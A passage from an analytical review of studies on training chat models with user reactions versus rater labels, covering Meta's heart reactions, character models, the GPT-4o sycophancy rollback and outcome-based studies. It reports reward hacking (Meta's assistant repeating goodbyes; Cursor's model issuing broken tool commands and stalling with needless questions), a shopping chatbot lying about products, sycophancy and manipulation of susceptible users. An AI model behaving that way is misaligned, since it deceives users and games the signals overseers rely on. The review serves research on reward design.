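None of these studies varies tone while keeping the rest of the reply the same. The closest evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, who used a language model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their messages. The model classified 84.5% as preferring a serious, formal tone and 4.9% as preferring a casual, friendly one, with no clear preference among the rest. If that is right, a policy that was formal with everybody would fail about one user in twenty, and average ratings would hardly show it. But the labels may reflect the tone of what users wanted written rather than the tone in which they wanted to be addressed. Someone who often asks for help with formal letters may still want casual replies. Jin and colleagues don't report whether their policies got better at matching tone.

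Few of the complaints that the Qwen Team collected are about tone. Communication problems, which include format and clarity, account for only 2.1% of them. Engineers may not care much how a coding assistant talks, or they may care but not think it worth a message. Misunderstandings are much more common, at 21.1%. In one case, an engineer corrects the assistant by writing, "Not the button on the list, but the button text in the popup".

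The team used these reactions to train a model, making stretches of work that had drawn approval more probable and those that had drawn complaints less probable. The resulting model solved 59.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 54.2% for a model trained to imitate the same sessions without regard to the engineers' reactions. On an internal benchmark, the figures were 28.1% and 14.8%. Unlike most of the targets in the other studies, these outcomes don't depend on a language model's opinion of the reply. They show that the reactions contain information that imitating the sessions misses. The team didn't train a model on outside raters' labels, so it's unknown whether raters could have supplied that information.

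The data on misunderstandings could help answer that question. Researchers could take requests that led users to complain of being misunderstood and show outside raters two replies, one with the original misreading and one that does what the user turned out to mean. The raters wouldn't see the complaint. If most of them chose the second reply, the intent could be inferred from the conversation, and a model could have learned it from ordinary labels. If they chose at random or preferred the misreading, the complaint would have provided information that more labels from the same raters could not.

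## Evidence from deployed products

A company with a popular chatbot can give a new version to a random group of users and measure how they respond. These users have their own reasons for chatting, and together they quickly send a million messages. Meta and OpenAI have both trained chat models on users' reactions and tested those models this way. Neither company reports testing a version trained on extra rater labels instead, so these tests are better evidence of how user signals change a chatbot than of whether rater labels could have done the same.

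### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, can attach a heart to a reply, which Meta calls a love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained Llama 3 70B on these hearts. Users attach one to only about 0.1% of messages, most often in personal writing, requests for recommendations and conversations that treat the assistant as a friend. They also often use a heart to end a conversation warmly.

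Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave them tended to come back. A 10-point increase in the rate at which a user gave hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for how many prompts people sent on the first day, but a cheerful person may still give more hearts and return more often whatever the assistant says.

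To predict hearts, the researchers trained a small reward model on a million examples, each with a reply and up to ten turns of conversation. They made sure 10% of the replies had hearts and labelled the rest 0. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* warns against treating silence as dislike. When users give hearts so rarely, a missing heart gives almost no information about whether they liked the reply. For example, if users like 60% of replies and give hearts to 0.1%, they still like about 60% of the replies without hearts.

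Users give hearts when they say goodbye and seldom in the middle of a task, so a reply can score well because of where it comes in the conversation, even if users like it no better than other replies. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the first higher 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising goodbyes, because the two replies usually belong to different conversations.

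The lack of pairs is a smaller problem. Han and colleagues took a public set of reply pairs judged by raters, kept one reply from each pair and marked it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single replies ranked new pairs only 3% less accurately than one trained on the full pairs. However, the raters had judged every pair, whereas users choose when to react.

The reward model was very good at comparing whole chat models. It scored ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave heart reactions when Meta tested those versions.

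### Warmer, and quicker to say goodbye

Han and colleagues then trained three policies, each with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 on a safety reward model, both trained on annotators' pairwise labels. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the policy. Meta randomly assigned users to the policies, and each policy answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
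|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Violations on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Change in reply length | – | +1% | −2% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts has a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 37%, and the 9.7% increase has an interval of just under 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one enthusiastic user can send many. The 9.7% increase could therefore be due to chance, but the 28% increase is much less likely to be.

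The most visible change was in tone. A sentiment classifier rated the replies as more positive, and the researchers noticed more cheerful wording and more exclamation marks. In one example where a user thanks the assistant, the original policy's reply tells them to take care and have a wonderful rest of the day, while the reply from the policy trained on hearts wishes them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Because the replies stayed about the same length, this is cleaner evidence about tone than most dataset studies offer.

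The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues considered it useful only for improving tone or style. It also gave low scores to proper refusals, which users seldom reward with a heart. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract these low scores.

They report that helpfulness fell by about 4% with the lower weight on hearts and 16% with the higher one. These percentages mean little, since only differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. The average score fell by 0.07 with the lower weight and 0.25 with the higher one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators would be predicted to prefer the original policy's reply about 52% and 56% of the time, respectively. The predicted loss is therefore modest, though no annotators compared the finished policies to confirm it.

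The increase in "bye" is reward hacking. In the training data, messages containing the word were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The policy with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. But the extra goodbyes can explain only a little of the 28% gain in hearts. Even if they attracted hearts at double the usual rate, they would have raised the total by about 2%.

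Both policies trained on hearts ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original, a less conspicuous change that matters more for implicit intent. The drop was about as large in the policy with the lower weight, for which Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking. In one of their examples, a user says that the day is going badly. The original policy ends by asking what is on the user's mind, whereas the reply with the higher heart score ends with reassurance and a list of resources. A policy trained on hearts would probably answer the message about redoing the report more warmly, but be less likely to find out whether the user wanted that.

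### Would raters have missed the warmth?

The policy trained only on annotators' labels was less warm than the ones trained on heart reactions, but annotators may still recognise and value warmth. They were judging helpfulness in general conversation, instruction following and reasoning, where they had to weigh a slight preference for a kind opening against whether the answer was right. If Meta had asked them which of two equally accurate replies was warmer, they might have chosen the cheerful one nearly every time.

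A policy trained with a weight of 0.3 on those warmth labels might have received as many hearts. Its replies might also have included "bye" less often, since raters who compare two replies to the same message can see that the user isn't leaving. The live test didn't include such a policy, so we can't tell whether hearts supplied information that raters lacked or only reflected a quality that Meta's annotators had not been told to look for.

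Training on the hearts also used its own prompts, taken from real conversations, so some of the change in tone may come from the extra training on those conversations. A fair comparison would use the same prompts for the raters' warmth labels.

Another weakness is that Meta evaluated the policies by counting hearts, the same signal it had trained them to earn. The increase in hearts shows that the training worked, but not that users gained anything they would value beyond the reply itself. Han and colleagues acknowledge that hearts are only a proxy for satisfaction.

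### Characters trained mainly on raters' labels

Another team at Meta relied on raters but asked them to judge something closer to users' enjoyment. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Raters read a character's description and a conversation, then chose the more engaging of two replies. A reward model trained on these choices provided the main reward.

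The characters' tone also became more positive and less preachy. A language model classified 47.3% of the first version's replies as positive in sentiment, compared with 55.6% of the seventh's. The share of replies without a preachy tone rose from 76.3% in version 4 to 90.9% in version 7. These changes came before the public launch in July 2024, so reactions from the product's large public audience can't have caused them. The team also changed its training examples and had annotators rewrite poor replies, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the results suggest that a model can become warmer without learning from users' heart reactions.

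Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback. In a small study, the predictors of continuing and of thumbs-up correlated highly with the raters' reward model. They ranked versions similarly, and their scores rose from version 7 to version 12. These signals may therefore add little information beyond the raters' labels.

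But two measures can agree on which version of a chatbot is better and still disagree about individual replies. Svikhnushina and Pu's outside raters, for instance, ranked whole chatbots much as users did but often misjudged single conversations. Nie and colleagues don't report how well the two kinds of model agreed on individual replies, or whether adding the user signals to the labels improved predictions.

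### Why the team kept user signals out of the main reward

Despite the high correlation, Nie and colleagues decided not to train the characters directly on user signals. They had noticed that users often left an early clarifying question unrated and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer it made possible. The thumbs-up predictor therefore learned to favour wordy answers over questions. Training on hearts could have halved the follow-up questions in Meta's assistant in the same way.

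Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor learned to reward flattery. The goodbyes in the heart experiment are a similar case.

The predictors also relied on cues unrelated to the reply. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied greatly between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could do well by recognising the activity. It could also rely on how satisfied the user had sounded in earlier turns. Pairwise labels avoid both problems because the two replies being compared share the same activity and earlier turns.

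Nie and colleagues therefore used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only as extra scores for choosing which replies to train on. A policy can still learn undesirable behavior from those replies, but it can't keep adjusting its own replies to raise the predicted scores.

The habits that a policy learns depend on what the signal measures. Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model on users' responses and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's account, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the model also learned to issue broken commands to its tools to avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary clarifying questions, since users can't reject an edit that it never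 makes. Meta's assistant, which also learned from users, came to ask fewer questions instead.

### Live tests and the failure of version 12

Meta tested each new version of its characters on random groups of users for a week, usually with about 10% of traffic in each group. It measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of the test's periods in which a user engaged with the characters at all. Depth is how much users engaged, counting only those who did so at least once. The table compares these results with the reward model's win rate, or how often it ranked the new version's reply above the old one's.

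| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate on users' prompts | Win rate on internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

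Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but by their own figures six did. Breadth fell slightly with version 8, though by less than the margin of error. Some of the gains came from images rather than from what the characters said. Letting the characters produce images on request raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9, and images they sent unprompted helped version 10.

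Version 12 had the highest win rate on users' prompts, yet people engaged with it slightly less. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy towards replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They now try to keep the win rate below 65%, ideally around 60%.

The evidence for that limit is weak, because versions 11 and 14 also exceeded it and were among the most successful. Unlike them, version 12 had a very high win rate on users' prompts but one well below half on internal prompts. A gap like that may be a better warning, although one failure is not enough to tell.

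The score that rose too far in version 12 came from a model of raters' preferences, so reward hacking is not limited to user signals. Nie and colleagues also cite the failure as a reason to keep user signals out of direct training, but they don't explain what part those signals played in it.

A policy can become more effusive even when the most obvious sign of it isn't rewarded. Nie and colleagues deleted every emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They think the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Another possibility is that the reward model gave higher scores to the excitable wording that tends to come with emojis. The team now cleans up the style of the training prompts as well as checking the reward.

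### What one label hides

The same team tested how much disagreement between raters matters. Three annotators judged each pair in a set taken from users' conversations, and the team trained reward models on different selections of the labels. They tested each model against one randomly chosen label per pair, and then against only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed.

| Labels used for training | Agreement with one random label | Agreement with unanimous labels |
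|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels, including conflicting ones | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

The training improved accuracy by about 4 points when measured against unanimous labels, but appeared to make almost no difference when measured against single labels. Noisy labels did little harm in training, where errors partly average out, but they hid the improvement in testing. A study of user signals could miss a real gain in the same way if it tests its predictions against only one label per pair.

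Testing only on pairs where all raters agreed probably leaves out many that differ only by a slight change in tone, so collecting more labels on the disputed pairs would be better than discarding them.

Some of the team's annotators read a finished conversation and judged the last reply, while others chatted with the character themselves and judged each reply as it came. The final reward model matched 74.6% of the readers' choices but only 65.0% of the chatters'. The chatters may have had wishes that the text didn't show, as we would expect if outsiders miss implicit intent, or their choices may just have been less consistent. Nie and colleagues attribute the gap to the changing nature of live conversation.

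### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down was only one of the suspected causes. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI doesn't say what made up the primary reward signal that these changes weakened, so the episode can't show that training on raters' labels leads to less flattery than training on users' reactions.

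Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model generally looked good, including those that tested its behaviour, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This live test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use. OpenAI had also trained the model on thumbs ratings, so the test was a poor safeguard against a model that had learned to please users.

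OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about the model's changed tone and style. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against the positive results from users and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

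So expert testers noticed something about the model's manner that users' reactions had not shown. Advocates of user signals usually expect the reverse, that the signals will reveal what raters miss. Unlike ordinary raters, though, the testers knew OpenAI's written principles for the model's behaviour and had long conversations with it, whereas a rater may see one pair of replies for a minute. When Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people single pairs, people chose the more effusively agreeable reply about half the time. Flattery may become obvious only when someone sees the same model agree with everything.

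We also know about this warning because it turned out to be right. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have had similar doubts about models that caused no trouble. If they have doubts about most new versions, those doubts are a weaker signal than this case suggests. The company now says it will block a release over such doubts even when its live tests look good.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Return visits alone would not be a safe measure of that satisfaction. Four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, said that users in the live test preferred the updated version and were more likely to come back to it daily. Han and colleagues had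 justified training on hearts partly by their link with return visits, and by that standard the GPT-4o update would have looked like a success.

### Votes from people who didn't ask

Public question-and-answer sites also record what people like, with far more reactions per reply. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Quora, Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu. They compared votes only between answers to the same question, because popular questions attract more votes whatever the answers are like.

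For a closer analysis, they chose 900 questions and took four answers to each, ranging from the least to the most popular. A language model scored every answer on logic (structure, evidence and reasoning), affect (emotion and appeals to shared values) and expression (readability, striking wording and quotable lines). On a sample of 100 questions, its scores closely matched those of two human annotators.

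The researchers then asked four language models, including DeepSeek, to write answers that would reach each level of popularity. The table shows how the three qualities correlate with popularity, using the actual level for real answers and the intended level for DeepSeek's.

| Quality | Real answers, subjective questions | Real answers, objective questions | DeepSeek's answers, subjective questions | DeepSeek's answers, objective questions |
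|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | −0.08 | −0.10 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Affect | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Expression | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

When DeepSeek wrote answers intended to attract more votes, it increased every quality, especially explicit logic. Real votes did not rise with explicit logic and rose only slightly with expression (a correlation of 0.2, or about 4% of the variation in votes). Affect, the quality closest to warmth, barely mattered. Votes also depend on who wrote the answer and when, so Zhang and colleagues treat them as a sign of engagement rather than a direct measure of preference.

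This comparison is between votes and the preferences of language models. No paid rater judged the answers that had different numbers of votes, so it can't show that real people respond to tone that raters overlook. Most of the voters also hadn't asked the question and won't have to live with the advice, so they aren't users in the sense that matters here. A stranger who upvotes a witty answer about a broken friendship is in much the same position as a rater, but is unpaid and has no instructions on what to look for.

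Zhang and colleagues had 100 students compare pairs of answers, one written by a person and one by a language model. In the 134 pairs that used unedited AI answers, the students thought the human answer looked more human 93.3% of the time, but 60.4% of the time they said they would be more inclined to like or endorse the AI answer. People who compare two answers side by side may reward thoroughness that voters scrolling through a page do not, but the study can't establish this because the answers in each pair also differed in authorship. Showing the students a popular and an unpopular human answer to the same question, with the votes hidden, would test whether raters miss what voters reward.

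## Studies that measure later effects on users

People give hearts, thumbs and upvotes before anyone knows how a reply will affect the user. These ratings can substitute for measuring outcomes only if the replies that people approve of more also leave them better off, and few studies have measured both approval and outcomes.

### Satisfied until the television arrives

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured both for a chatbot that advises shoppers. Each customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and either picks one of three products or buys nothing. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $800 when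 a $600 television would have met the requirement scores 0.75.

Liang and colleagues had a language model play the customer and make about 11,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. In one version, it judged them straight after choosing a product. In the other, called hindsight, it first learned whether the product met the requirement. As they trained a chatbot on the immediate judgements, the simulated customers' satisfaction kept rising while the value of their purchases fell below zero. In one case, this chatbot told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

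The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. Everyone rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
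| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

With about 100 people per chatbot, the difference between 3.74 and 3.69 is well within chance. People initially rated the two chatbots about equally, although one left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The immediate rating therefore fails Prentice's criterion.

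For the chatbot trained with hindsight, however, customers who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to make better purchases. There was no significant relation for the other chatbot. Immediate ratings may be a fair guide to later outcomes while an assistant is truthful, but not after training has taught it to mislead. A developer who checked the ratings only on the truthful chatbot would therefore have overestimated how well they worked for the other.

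Liang and colleagues explain this by what each kind of feedback depends on. A customer who rates the service immediately is predicting how the purchase will turn out, mostly from information the chatbot supplied. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, and the chatbot has convinced the customer that a set is 90% likely to be suitable. The customer then expects a value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. If the set is unsuitable, its actual value is −1 whatever the customer believes. The chatbot can raise the customer's estimate by making the customer more confident, but it can improve the actual result only by guiding the customer to a better choice. A simulated result also improves only with a better choice, provided that the program simulating it has no access to what the chatbot said.

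The experiment concerns facts, not tone, and the researchers gave participants the requirement to shop for. It doesn't show that users know something that raters can't. An outside rater with the product list would have caught the false claim about 8K without waiting for any result. Ordinary pairwise labels from such raters, which the study didn't include, might have trained an equally honest chatbot.

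### Warmth over four weeks

A customer discovers a false claim about a television when using it, but a warm manner may take weeks to affect a user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closest to a long-term test of tone. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, and added or subtracted different amounts of it to make five versions of the model. These ranged from a cold version that was formal and distant to a warm one that joked, expressed simulated emotion, claimed personal experiences and showed an interest in the user's life.

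The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half the topics were emotional and personal, and half were political. About 89% of participants finished. The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones. The figures are points on a scale from 0 to 100, except health, which is in standard deviations (SD).

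| Measure | Warmer minus colder |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| Likeable, average over the month | +5.4 |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Mood after each conversation | +2.5 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD |
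| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

Emotional health combines well-being with depression and anxiety, and social health combines loneliness with social connection. The confidence intervals rule out a benefit from warmth of more than 0.05 SD for emotional health and 0.10 SD for social health. A developer who chose the model people most enjoyed talking to would have picked a warmer one, but its users would have been no healthier a month later.

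First impressions did not even predict later impressions well. Over time, people liked the warmer versions less and the colder ones more, so the warmer versions' advantage in engagement shrank by 62%. Preference labels usually come from first encounters, so they would have overstated the eventual advantage by a factor of about 2.6.

The answers also depended on whether participants were asked if they liked a reply or if it helped. Participants never found the warmer versions more helpful, and this judgement stayed stable all month. Asking about helpfulness would have given the developer no reason to expect a health benefit, but also no warning that people were becoming more attached.

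This attachment is a reason not to treat return visits as proof of satisfaction. Over the month, 23% of participants became sadder about parting from the AI while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person would fit this pattern for every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one. The researchers set the schedule, so they measured people's wish to continue, not how often they would have returned on their own. But a policy trained to bring people back could learn to produce this wish.

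The moderately warm version scored highest for both appeal and attachment, and people liked the warmest one less. A reward model that gives warmth a single positive weight would therefore make the policy too warm. Some of the dislike may have been a reaction to content, because a model's claims to have had personal experiences are false as well as friendly.

The topic of conversation also affected enjoyment and benefit differently. In the first session, people who talked about emotional matters found the AI 3.9 points more likeable than people who talked about politics did. After four weeks, their emotional health was 0.06 SD worse than that of the politics group. Comparison with 1,506 people who had only one conversation suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than caused harm, since only the politics group seemed to have improved. This comparison is weaker evidence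 because the researchers did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them.

These comparisons are between groups, so they don't show whether the individuals who enjoyed their conversations most did better or worse than others. The experiment is strong evidence that immediate approval of a warm tone is a poor guide to health, but it can't show whether outside raters would have judged better than the users did, because none were asked to compare the replies.

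### Approval of conversations that may do harm

Rare harms are hard to study in an experiment with 2,000 people, so Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched for them in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave people with false beliefs, with moral judgements that were not their own, or with actions that went against their values. A language model rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe rating was for false beliefs, in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development.

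To see whether users approved, the researchers applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three risks, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average for all conversations. The researchers report that this was consistent across subjects, so it isn't simply that people who ask about relationships rate more generously than people who ask about code.

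The closest these data come to measuring outcomes, rather than potential harm, is conversations in which users reveal what happened. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The thumbs-up share for these conversations was well below average. It was above average for conversations with users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators, and most of these users still held the belief.

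So users' ratings reflected harm only when users had noticed it. The method partly explains even those low ratings, because the language model often classified an action as harmful when the user expressed regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is likely to press thumbs-down. People who regretted an action but never returned to say so aren't counted as harmed.

Tone and implicit intent both play a part here, but the study doesn't isolate either. False beliefs most often came from flattering agreement, often in emphatic language such as "CONFIRMED", so the tone came together with a false claim. The drafted messages look like failures to grasp intent, because users got the messages they asked for but presumably also wanted them to sound like their own. Users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. The risk ratings are also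 rough. Over 95% were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a conventional reward model favors disempowering replies, as users appear to. They created 360 prompts that invited such replies and had a Claude model write 32 replies to each. They then used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best reply from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering replies among those picked changed little as the samples grew. The reward model therefore did little to filter out these replies, but it didn't show the strong preference for them that users' thumbs ratings would suggest. If that holds for real conversations, adding thumbs ratings to its training could make it worse. However, the prompts were artificial, and the language model that graded the replies sometimes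 graded apparently equivalent replies differently.

In an earlier study that Liang and colleagues cite as an example of reward hacking, Williams and colleagues (2024) found that training on feedback from simulated users led models to manipulate the users who were susceptible to it. Because the study used older models and simulated users, it provides little evidence about how often products do this. It does show that developers can't rely on average ratings, because a model that treats most users well and manipulates a few may still get excellent ratings on average.

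Sharma and colleagues summarise an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which talking to a sycophantic model made people with real-life conflicts less willing to repair the relationship.

### Why more reactions don't solve the problem

A user's immediate reaction is reliable when the user can already see what matters, such as whether a reply about the report gives the correct section number. When the consequences come later, the user is reacting to a prediction of them, and collecting more reactions doesn't correct an error that most users share.

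Training then selects for the errors. Suppose a rating is the sum of the reply's real benefit and the user's misplaced optimism, and the two are unrelated, normally distributed and equally variable. Replies rated 2 points above average then have, on average, 1 point more benefit and 1 point more misplaced optimism. If the policy learns new ways to raise users' hopes, so that optimism has four times the variance of benefit, replies with the same rating have only 0.4 points more benefit.

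The real benefit to Liang's shoppers fell, which is a worse result than this simple model predicts. The model assumes that benefit and optimism are unrelated, but a chatbot that makes false promises raises shoppers' optimism in a way that reduces their benefit.

### Training on the effect itself

One alternative to training a reward model on people's ratings of replies is to train it on how the replies affect them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political claim before and after discussing it with a language model that was trying to persuade them. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train the reward model to predict the change in opinion from the conversation so far. At each turn, a chat model then wrote at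 least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

Using the reward model to choose replies from open models shifted opinions by a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The smallest open model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points of persuasion to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. For commercial models that had already been extensively trained, the gain averaged only 0.6 points. So a reward model can learn an effect on people from transcripts, and can then be used to choose new replies without measuring the new user's reaction.

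Changing someone's mind may help or harm them, depending on whether the new opinion is better founded, and the reward model had no information about that. With the open models, the share of factual claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. A user-impact signal can therefore be a bad thing to maximise even if it predicts its target well.

The persuasion came mainly from the substance of the arguments. Models persuaded best when the researchers told them to offer facts and evidence. They were less persuasive when told to draw out and listen to the person's views before arguing, which is closer to attending to implicit intent, than when simply told to be persuasive. In this setting, knowing the person's initial opinion, and in some versions their age, politics and other details, added only about 0.4 points to the persuasive effect.

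The researchers took most measurements right after the conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained, but this follow-up did not include the replies chosen by the reward model. The researchers also asked people to rate their conversations, but their main analysis doesn't test whether people were more likely to change their minds in conversations they liked.

Learning is an effect that is easier to call good. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained a mathematics tutor on a score with two parts:

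score = λ × chance of a correct next answer + (1 − λ) × teaching quality

A separate model predicted the chance that the student's next answer would be correct. GPT-4o scored teaching quality, including whether the tutor identified the mistake, gave a useful hint and encouraged the student. With the two scores weighted equally, DPO raised the predicted chance of a correct answer to 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for human tutors. The DPO-trained tutor's teaching score was about the same as GPT-4o's.

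In one exercise, the trained tutor did this by asking an easier question, which is less reassuring. The student was working out the profit on strawberries bought at $50 a dozen and sold at $30 a half dozen. GPT-4o worked out most of the step and asked for the total profit, while the trained tutor asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" The predicted chance of a correct answer was 0.59 for GPT-4o's question and 0.84 for the trained tutor's. Breaking a problem into manageable steps is good teaching, but a question this easy can also get a correct answer from a student who has learned nothing. The teaching score limits this risk, but a test a week later would limit it better.

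The researchers used dialogues in which GPT-3.5, rather than real people, played the students. They asked two university students to rank three replies at each of 50 points in the dialogues by how likely each reply was to lead to a correct answer. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on overall teaching quality was somewhat better but still low, with a correlation of 0.15.

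Raters may therefore be especially poor at predicting a reply's effect, even when they can judge its quality to some extent. But many of the replies were nearly tied, which would lower agreement between any two judges. Averaged over all 50 points, the trained tutor did better on both measures by a statistically significant margin. The study doesn't measure tone separately or test whether a student's satisfaction predicts learning.

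### The case for optimising well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that companies should offer at least one mode of their assistants that aims at users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. This mode would be optional and mainly for personal advice, where what people want to hear often differs from what would help them. They would keep the usual mode, which they think works well for tasks such as coding and summarising. Users would choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them as a coach would.

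They give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a kind reply and may be true, and a rater who sees it once has little reason to object. The same reply every few days for two months could help the person avoid facing the situation honestly. Each reply may get the tone and the user's intent right, but the harm comes from the repetition, which raters can't see when they compare two single replies.

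Anderson and colleagues describe three sources of training signals, ordered from least to most effort. Raters or models could score single replies for habits that psychologists associate with well-being, such as giving emotional support without endorsing a doubtful belief. Developers could train a model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its first part. Or they could follow up with users and compare whole conversations by how much regret or clarity users felt afterwards. The first option needs no signals from users. It amounts to giving raters better instructions, although someone would first have to check that the chosen habits lead to better outcomes.

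*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) also argues for changing the data, by collecting people's judgements repeatedly, because a single judgement can mislead when the consequences come later. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes using such measurements as rewards, or as limits that training may not cross. It also suggests that models could estimate effects such as loss of skill from users' messages. That would bring back some of the original difficulty, because the policy would be trained against a guess about the user.

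### Slow, noisy and hard to trace

Outcomes take time to appear. Cursor can update its coding model so often that a signal that takes four weeks to arrive could describe a version more than a hundred updates old. Some people also don't answer follow-ups, and they may differ from those who do.

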